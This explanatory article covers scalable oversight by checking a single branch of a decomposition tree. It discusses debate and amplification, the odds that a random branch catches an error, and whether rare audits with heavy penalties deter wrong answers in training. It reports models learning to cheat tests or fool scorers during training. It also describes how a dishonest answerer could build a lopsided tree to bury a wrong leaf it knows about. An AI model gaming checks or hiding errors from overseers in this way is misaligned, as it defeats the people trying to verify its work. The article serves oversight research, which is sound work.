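# Checking a Single Branch of a Decomposition Tree

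## Why an overseer would check only one branch

Checking a single branch of a decomposition tree is a method of scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research concerned with how people can judge AI work that is too long or too difficult to check directly. An overseer breaks the question of whether an answer is right into smaller questions, breaks one of those into smaller ones again, and continues until reaching one that a person can settle in a minute or two. The overseer leaves the other branches unchecked. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which argued that one path through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree if strong adversaries choose that path.

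The need to check only one branch arises mainly in training, where people score a model's answers and the scores shape its later behaviour. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in these texts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but having an expert read an entire contract to produce one training label is too expensive. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that goes through hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs one yes or no for each law the company may have broken. These outputs are short, but they are hard to check because of the amount of material behind them.

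The model that produces the answer need not decompose anything. Developers can train it end to end, and it can work in whatever way its training has favoured, because the overseer uses decomposition only to evaluate the result. Irving and colleagues stress that their method places no restriction on how the models are built. They compare it with the Go program AlphaZero, whose neural network has nothing to do with the tree of Go moves even though its training searched that tree. This freedom is useful because, as *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out, solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than treating it whole. A model that had to work piece by piece might therefore perform worse than one that did not.

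Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, called this use of decomposition "factored evaluation" and illustrated it with Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp. A judge who has not read an article on the project must choose between the answers of two experts, who have read all of it, on whether the carrier could have worked. The judge asks for the best argument on one side, then how strong it is, then whether a claim against it is true, and finally compares two quotations about a small test boat.

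### A tree for one question

Suppose a model has written a 200-page research report for a town council, and its main claim is that free buses cut car traffic. The question at the top of the tree, the root, is whether this claim is justified. The answerer, which is the model whose answer is being checked, says yes and splits the question into three sub-questions. Do the town's traffic counts show a fall after the buses became free? Did traffic hold steady in similar towns that kept their fares? Were the counting sites chosen before anyone saw the results? The answerer also answers yes to each sub-question.

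The combining rule is the agreed way to get a question's answer from the answers to its sub-questions. At the root of this tree, all three sub-questions must be answered yes. One level down, the question about similar towns splits into one question each for Northam, Eastbury and Westford, and the rule there might be that the majority decides. A person can tell from one table of counts whether traffic held steady in Eastbury, so that question is a leaf, a question at the bottom of the tree that a judge can answer directly.

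If the other two sub-questions also split in three, the tree has width 3 (the number of sub-questions per question) and depth 2 (the number of levels below the root), so it has nine leaves. A branch is a path from the root to one leaf, such as the path from the main claim through the similar towns to the Eastbury table.

Now suppose the main claim is wrong because traffic fell just as much in the similar towns. The answerer has said yes at the root, and the combining rule requires three more yeses below it, so at least one of those must be false. Here, the false one is the answer about similar towns. Under the majority rule, some of the answers about particular towns must then be false too, and a judge who opens the right table will see one. As long as each split is fair, a wrong answer at the root always leads to a path of wrong answers down to at least one leaf. The answerer can avoid this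 only by giving sub-answers that don't add up under the rule, which anyone can notice without knowing anything about buses.

The result therefore depends heavily on the combining rule and on whether the split is fair. In the formal version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all parties agree on the rule before the check begins. The rule may disallow splits whose soundness is hard to verify, and a model that proposes one loses at once. In the paper's example, a social science research agent defends a statistical assumption, which stands if most published papers on the subject support it. Li, Xun and colleagues also note that the answerer usually builds the tree during the check, splitting only the questions the check reaches, so the rest is never written down.

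### What a full tree costs, and who pays

A judge can easily check nine leaves, but a full tree of width q and depth d has q^d leaves, which is a million at width 10 and depth 6. At one minute per leaf, checking one answer would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A single branch of the same tree has six steps and ends in one leaf.

Even small trees need many judgments when people check every step. In an experiment by Ought (2020), experts read a film review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. Other participants then judged one step each without seeing the others, and the claim passed only if every step looked valid. The 49 two-level trees averaged 4.2 steps, and Ought collected 1,552 judgments on them, or about 32 per claim. The number was high partly because judges disagreed widely, so each step needed several of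 them. At the same rate of about 7.5 judgments per step, the million-leaf tree would need 7.5 million judgments for its leaves alone. Ought said it hoped that untrained judges would eventually spot-check complex arguments by experts.

The judge's time is only one of the costs. The answerer has to compute the sub-answers it states, and many schemes add an opponent, a second model that earns its reward by defeating a wrong answer and does computation of its own. Different schemes shift the burden among the three, as the tree of width 10 and depth 6 shows:

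| Way of checking | Judge | Answerer | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every leaf | 1,000,000 leaf questions | lays out the whole tree | none needed |
| Write out the whole tree; opponent points to an error | 1 leaf question | about 1.1 million sub-answers | searches all of them |
| Expand one branch, once | 1 leaf question | 60 sub-answers | at most 6 choices among 10 |

The sixty sub-answers in the last row are not all easy to work out, and those near the root may be almost as hard as the main question. Finding the false one among ten may also be harder for an opponent than writing all ten was for the answerer. A single run of the check may miss the error, and repeating the check multiplies every entry in the row.

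The middle row shows how little the judge may have to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count only the bits that a judge must read. In one of their constructions, the answerer writes down the result of every step of a computation and the opponent names one step as faulty. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step the opponent means and three more to check it. This measure doesn't limit the length of the debate, and here the answerer has to write about a million values. Li and colleagues point out the same limitation in an earlier protocol that needs a single human judgment. The models still have to do work proportional to the full tree, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases.

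Guan and colleagues measured the number of judgments and the running time separately in a small experiment without an opponent. A program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for the human judge, and the computations being checked called it between 256 and 67 million times. The checker called it a median of about 76 times across that range. The check took less time than redoing the computation only when the computation made about seven million calls or more. For smaller problems, the check used fewer judgments but took longer, which is worthwhile if the judge is a person but not if it is a fast program.

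In practice the judge is often a program, at least in part. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most cases. They reason that judging is easier than debating and takes less data to learn. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the models under training can rely on their own predictions of human judgment, so training uses only as many human judgments as the judge's side requests. However, in its 2018 announcement of the debate proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI acknowledged that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, and might lose out commercially to less safe methods that use less computation.

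### Two methods that look similar

Reading a random excerpt of the output also takes little effort, and it is easy to mistake for checking a branch. An inspector who opens the bus report at page 73 learns whether page 73 is accurate, but a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Li and colleagues mention the analyst who computes hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then builds the paper on the most surprising one; each printed number may be correct. In a tree, the answerer must state whether the analyst chose the subgroups in advance, because the combining rule requires an answer, and a branch can then lead to the point where that answer is wrong. Even a branch drawn at random differs from an excerpt, because each step down the branch connects the leaf to the main claim.

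This protection covers only what the tree includes. In Ought's experiment, nine false claims passed under one setting of the scoring rule, and in eight of those cases the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Rebuttals could consist only of quotations from the review, so nobody could directly point out the missing evidence.

Who selects the material also matters. In a toy experiment that OpenAI reported in the same announcement, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random non-black ones, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them and the liar had to name its false digit beforehand. The game involved no decomposition, so it is evidence for adversarial selection but little evidence about trees.

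Amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, does use a tree, so the confusion is more understandable here. A person splits a hard question into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to produce that combined answer by itself, and the improved model answers the sub-questions in the next round. Each round decomposes only one level, but over many rounds the model comes to approximate a very large team of people. The model does not learn a decomposition procedure of its own and may end up solving the task in a completely different way.

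Amplification puts the model's sub-answers straight into the training target, relying on earlier rounds to have made them good, so any false sub-answer becomes part of what the model learns. An overseer who checks a branch is looking for false sub-answers, and so treats each one as a claim by an interested party and may demand that the answerer defend it one level further down.

Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people, told Daniel Filan in an interview that amplification imitates all the parts of the tree, while debate takes one path down it. One path is far easier to study, because a tree of thirty questions needs thirty people who do not share context, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. The two methods developed from the same line of thought, and Irving and colleagues describe ways to bring them closer together, such as training the question-asking model to expose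 inconsistencies in the answers.

### Who chooses the branch, and what a guarantee covers

Since the judge sees only one leaf, whoever picks the path decides which errors can be found. One option is to choose at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses no opponent, and the checker itself spot-checks a few randomly chosen judgments. Li and colleagues keep an opponent but have it draw each sub-question at random, with probabilities computed from the combining rule.

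The opponent can also deliberately choose which branch to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this older approach with a model that submits a large change to a software project. A second model, acting as reviewer, claims that one function returns a wrong value. When the first model traces through the function, the reviewer disputes a single call to an outside library, and then the version of that library in use. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code. In the paper's new protocol, the opponent only assigns a probability to each sub-claim, and the answerer chooses the sub-claim where it thinks the opponent has gone wrong.

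To compare such schemes, researchers borrow two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak checker can question a powerful but untrusted prover. Completeness means that a correct answer can pass the check. Soundness means that a wrong answer fails it with at least a stated probability, however the answerer behaves. A useful check needs both properties, because it could be complete by accepting every answer or sound by rejecting every answer. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, an honest answerer always passes with a correct answer, and a dishonest one passes with a wrong answer at most a third of the time. Requiring the answer to pass five independent runs would lower that limit to 1 in 243.

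Both properties come with conditions. Completeness requires an answerer that can find a suitable way to split the question, and some questions may have no such split. Chen and colleagues explain that if a conclusion depends on every one of a million judgments being correct, and the judgments follow no pattern, a checker would have to verify them all. They therefore give guarantees for two special cases. In the first, the conclusion survives a few errors. In the second, the judgments follow a strict algebraic pattern (formally, a low-degree polynomial), which lets the checker verify even a fragile conclusion. Soundness in a scheme with an opponent usually requires the opponent to play well.

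A guarantee can also hold for each answer or only on average. The protocol of Li and colleagues has the stronger kind, so whenever an answer is wrong, the check has at least a known chance of exposing it. The 2025 protocol, in which the answerer chooses the path, is sound only on average over the questions that come up in training. It could fail consistently on some questions and still satisfy its theorem, provided those questions are rare. This may be enough for training, because a model trained to win as often as possible then does best by being honest on all but a small fraction of questions. But a town council deciding whether to buy more buses based on one report needs that report to be right, and an average over thousands of other reports gives it little assurance of that.

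Barnes made a similar distinction in the interview. A single debate's transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. The method's main purpose is to provide a training signal that, over many debates, produces a model that answers correctly.

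## What one randomly drawn branch can catch

Drawing the branch at random is the simplest option, because the checker needs neither an opponent nor any idea of where an error might be. At each question, the checker picks a sub-question at random and asks the answerer to defend its sub-answer, repeating this until it reaches a leaf the judge can settle. The method can work because a wrong answer at the root must depend on at least one wrong answer below it.

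### Following a wrong answer down

A combining step is valid if correct answers to the sub-questions always combine into the correct answer to the question above them. Suppose every combining step in the tree is valid and the root answer is wrong. The answerer states an answer to each sub-question, and the checker confirms that these answers combine, under the agreed rule, into the root answer. If all the sub-answers were correct, the root answer would be correct too, so at least one sub-answer is wrong.

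The same reasoning applies to that wrong sub-answer, and so on for d levels, until a wrong answer sits at a leaf where the judge can see it. Li and colleagues base their protocol's soundness proof on this argument. An answerer who tries to break this line of wrong answers by giving only correct sub-answers at some level fails the consistency check there and loses. The proof shows that an unbroken line exists but does not identify which branch it follows.

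Programmers use the same descent to find bugs, in a technique called algorithmic debugging that Shapiro introduced in 1982. *Report on a User Test and Extension of a Type Debugger* (2014) gives two rules for it. If a step has gone wrong and none of the steps below it has, that step is the source of the error. Otherwise, the search moves to a step below that has gone wrong and repeats. *Optimal Divide and Query* (Insa and Silva, 2011) gives the example of a faulty sorting program that turns the list 1, 3 into 3, 1. The debugger asks the programmer whether the intermediate results are right. Sorting the list 3 gave 3, which is right, so the debugger drops that part of the tree. Inserting 1 into the list 3 gave 3, 1, which is wrong. Inserting 1 into an empty list gave 1, which is right. The bug must therefore be in the insertion step itself, which compares two numbers the wrong way round.

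The programmer in this example can judge every result, large or small, so the search is very fast. In one of Insa and Silva's tests, on a tree of 4,619 steps, the best strategy found the bug after an average of roughly 12 questions, or 0.27% of the steps. A judge overseeing a long report can settle only the leaves, so the checker has no verdicts to guide it at the splits above and chooses a branch at random instead.

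### Wrong leaves, invalid steps and harmless errors

The sorting example also differs from the proof in that its line of wrong answers stops partway down, above a correct result, because the combining step is broken. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) calls a step "locally faulty" when everything it relies on is valid but its conclusion is not. A judge could open every leaf below such a step and find nothing wrong.

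Ought found a good example in its film-review experiment. The claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. It had four sub-claims: the reviewer stressed the film's political statements about Chinese history, stressed its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. All four could be true and the claim still false, because the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice this, although Ought asked some of them to assume that the sub-claims were true and say how likely the main claim then was. Ought's two-level trees had 49 steps of this kind out of 207, one at the top of each tree. A checker who opened only leaves would have skipped all 49.

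Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe debaters using the same trick, making claims that were each correct but misleading together. They responded by adding a question to every round, asking which answer is better given the questions and answers in that round. This makes the combining step a sub-question that the check can follow. It also widens the tree, and in a tree of width 10 and depth 3 it lowers the chance of reaching any particular leaf from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,331. The judge could instead rate every combining step along the drawn branch, which takes three more judgments per draw. The judge would then rate a bad step at the root on every draw, and a bad step just above the leaves on 1 draw in 100.

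Some errors don't affect the main claim. In the bus report, the answer about similar towns follows the majority of Northam, Eastbury and Westford. If traffic fell in Westford and the answerer says it held steady, the sub-answer is wrong, but the other two towns still form a majority and the main claim stands. A random branch may well end at the Westford table, and if the overseer then rejects the whole report, it rejects a correct answer.

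In practice, a true claim can fail because its tree contains a mistake. Under one setting of Ought's scoring, which failed a claim over a single invalid step, 12 of the 24 true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who had built the trees contributed substantially to 8 of those failures. The protocol of Li and colleagues is equally strict, because the answerer loses whenever the judge disagrees at the leaf. Its guarantee that a correct answer always passes holds only if the answerer also gets every sub-answer right.

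When the root is true only if all the sub-answers are true, no error is harmless, because a single false yes anywhere makes the root wrong. A wrong root may therefore have only one wrong leaf beneath it, and a random draw catches the error only if it lands on that leaf.

### The chance of hitting the wrong leaf

In a full tree of width q and depth d, suppose an answer is true only if all its sub-answers are true. If exactly one leaf is wrong, the wrong answers form a single path from the root to that leaf. At each split along this path, the checker has a 1/q chance of choosing the sub-question that stays on it. The chance of reaching the wrong leaf after d splits is therefore q^-d, or one over the number of leaves.

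This is also the lowest possible chance for a full tree with valid combining steps, whatever the rule, because a wrong root always has at least one such line below it. Other rules can force the answerer to tell more lies. For example, a majority vote with a wide margin flips only if many sub-answers are wrong, so a random draw finds a wrong one far more often.

If a single draw has a small chance p of catching the error, the checker needs about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of catching it.

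| Width | Depth | Leaves | Chance that one draw finds a single wrong leaf | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

At width 10 and depth 3, the checker needs about 3,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding an error that it would certainly find by reading all 1,000 leaves once. With 1,000 draws, the chance is only 63%, because many draws repeat leaves the judge has already seen. A checker that remembered those leaves and never repeated one would need 950 draws for a 95% chance. But remembering leaves works only if the tree stays the same between draws, and an answerer who writes out only the branch being examined can split the question differently each time.

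In the binary tree of depth 20, one randomly drawn branch finds a single wrong leaf only about once in a million times, even though each split has just two sub-questions and a branch is only 20 steps long. In training, a heavy penalty for each failed check might make up for these odds, but it does not help someone decide whether a particular answer is right.

Li and colleagues prove that the checker would gain little by choosing its leaves more cleverly. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, all true, and a checker opens at most m of them by any method. Some leaf then has at most an m in 1,000 chance of being opened. Making that leaf false also makes the root false. Unless the checker opens that leaf, it sees the same things as before and gives the same verdict. A checker that is right 95% of the time about both trees therefore has to open at least 900 leaves. This holds even if the checker can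 see the whole tree and question the answerer as much as it likes.

The proof assumes that the checker can learn about a leaf only by having it judged. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a helper already knows which leaf is wrong, or where the judgments follow an algebraic pattern, which Chen and colleagues exploit.

Barnes and Christiano reached a similar conclusion from their experiments with human debaters. If the debaters cannot find the flaws themselves, the overseer can trust an argument only when random checking would have found a flaw, so the argument must be either small or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They add that if there is enough computing power to check enough steps at random, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check all of it.

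### When the answerer designs the tree

In a full tree, every leaf is equally likely to be drawn. But the answerer usually proposes the splits, and it can propose uneven ones.

Suppose the main claim of the bus report depends on eleven tables all being accurate. If the answerer lists them as eleven sub-questions, a random draw lands on each table one time in eleven. The answerer could instead split the claim into two sub-questions, whether Table 1 is accurate and whether the other ten are. If the draw goes to the other ten, the answerer splits them into Table 2 and the remaining nine, and so on through ten splits. Every split is valid, but half of all draws now end at Table 1, a quarter at Table 2, and only one in 1,024 at Table 11. *Approximating the Chromatic Polynomial* (2016) gives the general rule that the chance of reaching a point in a tree is one over the product of the numbers of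 options at each choice on the way. For Table 11, that product is ten twos multiplied together.

An answerer who knows that one table is wrong can therefore put it at the bottom of the tree. The checker then needs 3,067 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 32 if each draw were equally likely to pick any of the eleven tables. Reading all the tables takes eleven judgments.

The trick works only if the answerer has some idea which table is wrong. The chances of reaching the eleven leaves add up to one whatever the tree's shape, so if the wrong table is in a random position, a draw finds it one time in eleven on average. Honest mistakes are therefore no harder to find, on average, in a lopsided tree, though deliberate ones can be much harder.

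The checker can undo the trick by weighting its choices. *Estimating the Number of Nodes and Paths in a DAG* (Rote, 2026) studies random walks as a way to estimate the size of trees and related structures. Its ideal weighting for a tree is to choose each option in proportion to the size of what lies below it. In the bus example, the checker would go to Table 1 with probability 1/11 and to the rest with probability 10/11, from there to Table 2 with probability 1/10, and so on. The probability of reaching Table 11 is then 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × … × 1/2 = 1/11.

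To use these weights, the checker has to know how many leaves lie below each sub-question before it chooses one. The number is clear for "The other ten tables are accurate", but a question such as whether the town picked its counting sites fairly could lead to two leaves or two thousand. The checker cannot count them in advance because the answerer writes the tree as the check proceeds.

It could try to estimate the shape with the method Rote studies, which goes back to Donald Knuth in the 1960s. The method follows one random path to the end and multiplies together the numbers of options along the way. The average over many paths is correct, but a single path can be badly off. On the lopsided tree of eleven leaves, half of the paths give an estimate of 2 leaves and a quarter give 4, while one in 512 gives 1,024. In one of Rote's tests, on a graph of 40,320 points, a thousand paths gave an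 average of 77,136, and a single path with an estimate of 48 million contributed more than half of the sum. Favouring points with more options below them reduced the typical error to about a third. Rote's graphs have a fixed shape, but a dishonest answerer can choose the shape that misleads the estimate most.

The checker could instead have the answerer declare, at each split, the most leaves that each sub-question can need, and then draw a sub-question with probability proportional to its declared number. These numbers could not add up to more than the number declared for the question above, and the judge would have to be able to settle directly any question declared as a single leaf. An answerer who understated the part containing the error would run out of leaves while defending it. The fractions then cancel as they did for Table 11, so one draw exposes a wrong root answer with probability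 at least 1/N, where N is the total declared at the root. An answerer can still declare a huge total, but the checker sees it at the start and knows how many draws it would need. An honest answerer, however, must know roughly how long its argument will be before writing it.

In some tasks the checker can avoid the problem by writing the list itself. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists everything that must hold: each session has to fit the availability of its room and speakers, and no two sessions that share a room or a speaker may overlap. If the schedule is bad, checking one randomly drawn item exposes it with a probability of at least one over the length of the list, whatever the model says in reply. Unlike a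 schedule, a 200-page research report can't be broken down into such a list mechanically, so overseers need the answerer to propose the splits.

### How much a clean check should reassure

The overseer usually learns very little from a draw that ends at a correct leaf. As Barnes and Christiano put it, a checked step is always correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in a dishonest one.

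Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the answer is wrong, and that a draw would expose a wrong answer one time in eight. Out of 1,000 such answers, 100 are wrong. The draw exposes 12.5 of these on average and passes the other 87.5, along with all 900 correct answers. One clean draw therefore lowers the chance of error from 10% to 87.5 / 987.5, or about 8.9%. It takes 18 clean draws in a row to bring it below 1%, even though the tree may have only eight leaves. If the detection chance is 1 in 1,000, a single clean draw lowers the chance of error from 10% to 9.99%.

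A 95% chance of detecting an error is also different from being 95% sure that the answer is right. If the overseer starts from a 10% chance of error and makes all 2,995 draws in the tree of 1,000 leaves without finding an error, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 0.6%. If it starts from a 90% chance of error, the same result lowers that chance only to 31%.

People often have no good figure to start from. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for one by keeping a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by the highest chance a wrong answer has of passing, which is 7/8 in the example above. The overseer accepts the answer once the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a wrong answer at or below 5%. Reaching 20 takes 23 passes, the same number as in the table. As they point out, the score is not the probability that the answer is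 correct. It also doesn't measure how many wrong answers the overseer should expect to see.

The scoring rule counts only checks with a known chance of catching an error. An organiser who notices something odd in the schedule may find a conflict by asking about it, but a good reply to such a question adds nothing to the score. If the organiser draws at random in half of the rounds and follows hunches in the rest, the guaranteed chance of catching an error halves, from 1 in 8 to 1 in 16.

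All of these figures assume a judge who never misjudges a leaf. Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes in both directions. A judge who overlooks one wrong leaf in ten raises the number of passes needed only from 23 to 26. Wrong rejections do much more harm, because every additional check gives a correct answer another chance to fail. If the judge wrongly rejects one good leaf in a hundred, a correct answer has about a 79% chance of getting through 23 checks but practically no chance of getting through 2,995. To let nine out of ten correct answers through that many checks, the judge could wrongly reject only about one good leaf in 28,000.

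## Whether rare checks deter wrong answers in training

A low chance of catching a wrong answer may be less of a problem in training than in judging a single report, because training aims to stop the model from producing wrong answers. The overseer can miss most of them, as long as wrong answers earn less reward on average than honest ones.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let p be the detection chance, which is q^-d for a single wrong leaf in a full tree. Let g be the gain, the extra reward that an unexposed wrong answer earns compared with an honest one. Let L be the penalty, the amount by which an exposed wrong answer falls below an honest one. On average, a wrong answer then earns (1 − p)·g − p·L more than an honest one, so honesty pays when

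p·L > (1 − p)·g

If a check exposes a wrong answer one time in eight, the penalty for being caught has to be more than 7 times the gain from going uncaught to deter wrong answers. At 1 in 1,000 it has to be more than 999 times the gain, and at 1 in a million, more than 999,999 times.

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. The offender keeps the gain even after a conviction, so at p = 1/1,000 the fine must be 1,000 times the gain, one unit more than above. Because catching offenders costs money and collecting fines costs almost nothing, Becker concludes that the cheapest policy against offenders who are indifferent to risk is to catch very few and fine them enormously. That would suit an overseer whose judges are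 expensive. But Becker also mentions a common view among court judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, this means that offenders like risk, and if so, a detection chance near zero is no longer the best choice.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's model to language models. In their version, training favours good behaviour when the audit probability, multiplied by the gap between the reward for good behaviour and the punishment for bad, exceeds the gain from misbehaving. In their definition, a model has an incentive towards a behaviour if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

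They also point out that when a second trained model decides whether to check, heavier penalties make wrong answers rarer and so make checking less worthwhile for that model. At the equilibrium of their game, doubling the gap between reward and punishment halves the rate of checking and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. A checker that draws a branch for every answer, at a rate fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

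### What announced audits did to village officials

Some evidence on deterrence comes from human behaviour. Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) ran a randomised experiment in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, each about to build a road with money from a national programme. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, and surveyors collected local prices and wages, to estimate what each road had really cost and compare it with what the village claimed to have spent.

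In villages that expected an audit, 19.2% of the road spending was missing, compared with 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the statistical method and the items included, and Olken settles on about eight. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

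In Olken's study, nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when villages were certain to be audited. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly faulty paperwork that could not support a prosecution, so punishment was much less likely than an audit. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, missing spending fell to about 6%. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine. Olken suggests that one form of corruption may have replaced another.

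The experiment provides little evidence about rare checks with heavy penalties, because it raised the audit rate straight from 4% to 100%. Olken suggests that a rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit, but did not test an intermediate rate. The study also covered only one round of projects, which was too short for villages to develop the relationships with auditors that make bribery easier.

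The officials also changed their behaviour after an announcement, before anyone had punished them. The nearest equivalent for a model is a line in its instructions, such as the note in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) that a human auditor reviews every file change. Such a line can influence a model that already responds to warnings. But the training at issue here is reinforcement learning, which works through rewards for answers the model has already given, so a penalty has no effect until a check exposes a wrong answer.

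### Limits on the penalty

A penalty of 999 times the gain is impossible if the model can only win or lose each check. If the largest possible penalty equals the gain, the chance of detecting a wrong answer has to be above 1/2 to deter it. If the largest possible penalty is ten times the gain, the chance has to be above 1/11. Checking one random branch gives a chance that high only in very small trees or in trees where a wrong root requires many wrong leaves.

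If a correct answer always passes the check and is rewarded as much as an undetected wrong one, even a tiny chance of detection makes honesty the better choice. Rare checks may not be enough when the model cannot answer correctly, or when a correct answer impresses people less than a wrong one. The honest alternative is then a weak answer or an admission of failure, which may get very little reward.

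In *hacktrace* (2026), models trained to write programs that pass visible tests learned to cheat. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions cheated. *hacktrace* then subtracted a penalty when a detector recognised a shortcut. With a penalty weight of 1 or less, a detected shortcut could still score higher than an honest program that failed the tests. After 120 training steps at a weight of 1, 30–39% of the passing solutions still cheated. At a weight of 10, the best version of the detector reduced this to 1.5%. The detectors scored the solutions directly, so they were far more likely to notice a shortcut than one random branch is to reach a single wrong leaf, yet the small penalties still did not stop the cheating quickly.

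### Rewards that arrive before the first penalty

Becker's offender weighs the odds before acting. A model in training isn't given the odds, and each unexposed wrong answer that earns a gain makes similar answers more likely. If the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000, there is an even chance that the first 692 wrong answers all go unexposed. A penalty that satisfies the inequality still pushes the model towards honesty on average over a very large number of answers. But a training run is finite, and the model can develop a habit of giving such wrong answers long before the first penalty.

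Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) directly tested the trade-off between frequency and severity. They trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter language model against an automatic scorer that it could learn to fool. For a random share of answers, they replaced this score with a score from two stronger scorers and subtracted a fine if the first score was much too high. They audited 2%, 5% or 20% of the answers and set the fines at 50, 20 and 5 units respectively, so that the audit rate multiplied by the fine was always the same. Becker's model predicts equal deterrence in all three cases.

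Two other language models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. The trained model won 66.6% of the comparisons without audits, 67.2% with rare, heavy fines, and 71.4% with frequent, light ones. The rare fines still halved the share of the model's apparent improvement that the stronger scorers did not confirm. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable training. Under the rare fines, the largest correction to a single answer was almost four times as large as under the frequent ones, and a few fined answers dominated each update.

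The lowest audit rate in the experiment was still twenty times a 1 in 1,000 detection chance. Each update used 512 answers. If a tenth of them were wrong and a check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing each wrong one, only about one update in twenty would contain an exposed error, and in the other nineteen every wrong answer would be rewarded.

### Penalties for correct answers

Judges also make mistakes, and a large penalty makes those mistakes more harmful. Suppose a check of a wrong answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a bad leaf, and the judge always recognises a bad leaf but wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. An honest answer is then penalised in 1% of checks, and a wrong answer in about 1.1%. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 89 of every 100 penalties fall on honest answers, compared with 90 if penalties were assigned at random.

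Random mistakes of this kind do not reverse the incentive, because they cancel the gain from a wrong answer exactly as often as they cancel the extra penalty for it. The inequality stays the same, but the difference becomes very hard to detect. With a perfect judge, a single penalty proves that an answer was wrong, and about 3,000 wrong answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With the 1% error rate, 3,000 honest answers receive about 30 penalties and 3,000 wrong ones about 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It takes about 85,000 answers of each kind, 28 times as many as with a perfect judge, before the expected difference of roughly 84 penalties is twice the typical chance variation. A full training run by Wang and colleagues produced about 307,000 answers. If a tenth of them were wrong, the whole run would contain too few wrong answers to reach this standard.

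Wrongful penalties also discourage answering at all. With a penalty of 999 times the gain and a 1% error rate, an honest answer loses about ten times the gain on average, so a model that can decline a question without penalty may do best by declining. Agarwal and colleagues saw almost universal abstention when they trained a problem-solving model without an auditor, so training can also lead to abstention for other reasons.

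*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) describes a similar loss in a simulation of applicants who can cheat a selection system, where an honest applicant loses 16% of the expected penalty for cheating. Combinations of audit rate and penalty with the same product deter the same cheats but have different side effects. The firm running the system does best with the harshest penalties, while the benefit to everyone involved is greatest at a moderate mix of audits and penalties.

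### From training to deployment

A failed check during training changes the model, but after training it can only lead the overseer to reject that particular answer. Deterrence therefore lasts only if training continues or the habits formed in training carry over to new work.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) choose the second option in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers send questions to an isolated data centre, where the agent works for about twelve hours and returns something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre.

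The argument depends on four claims. Training must have taught the agent to play a debate game well, and an agent that plays it well must answer correctly in all but a small fraction of cases. This error rate must not rise much during deployment, and the agent must be unable to cause unacceptable harm at that rate.

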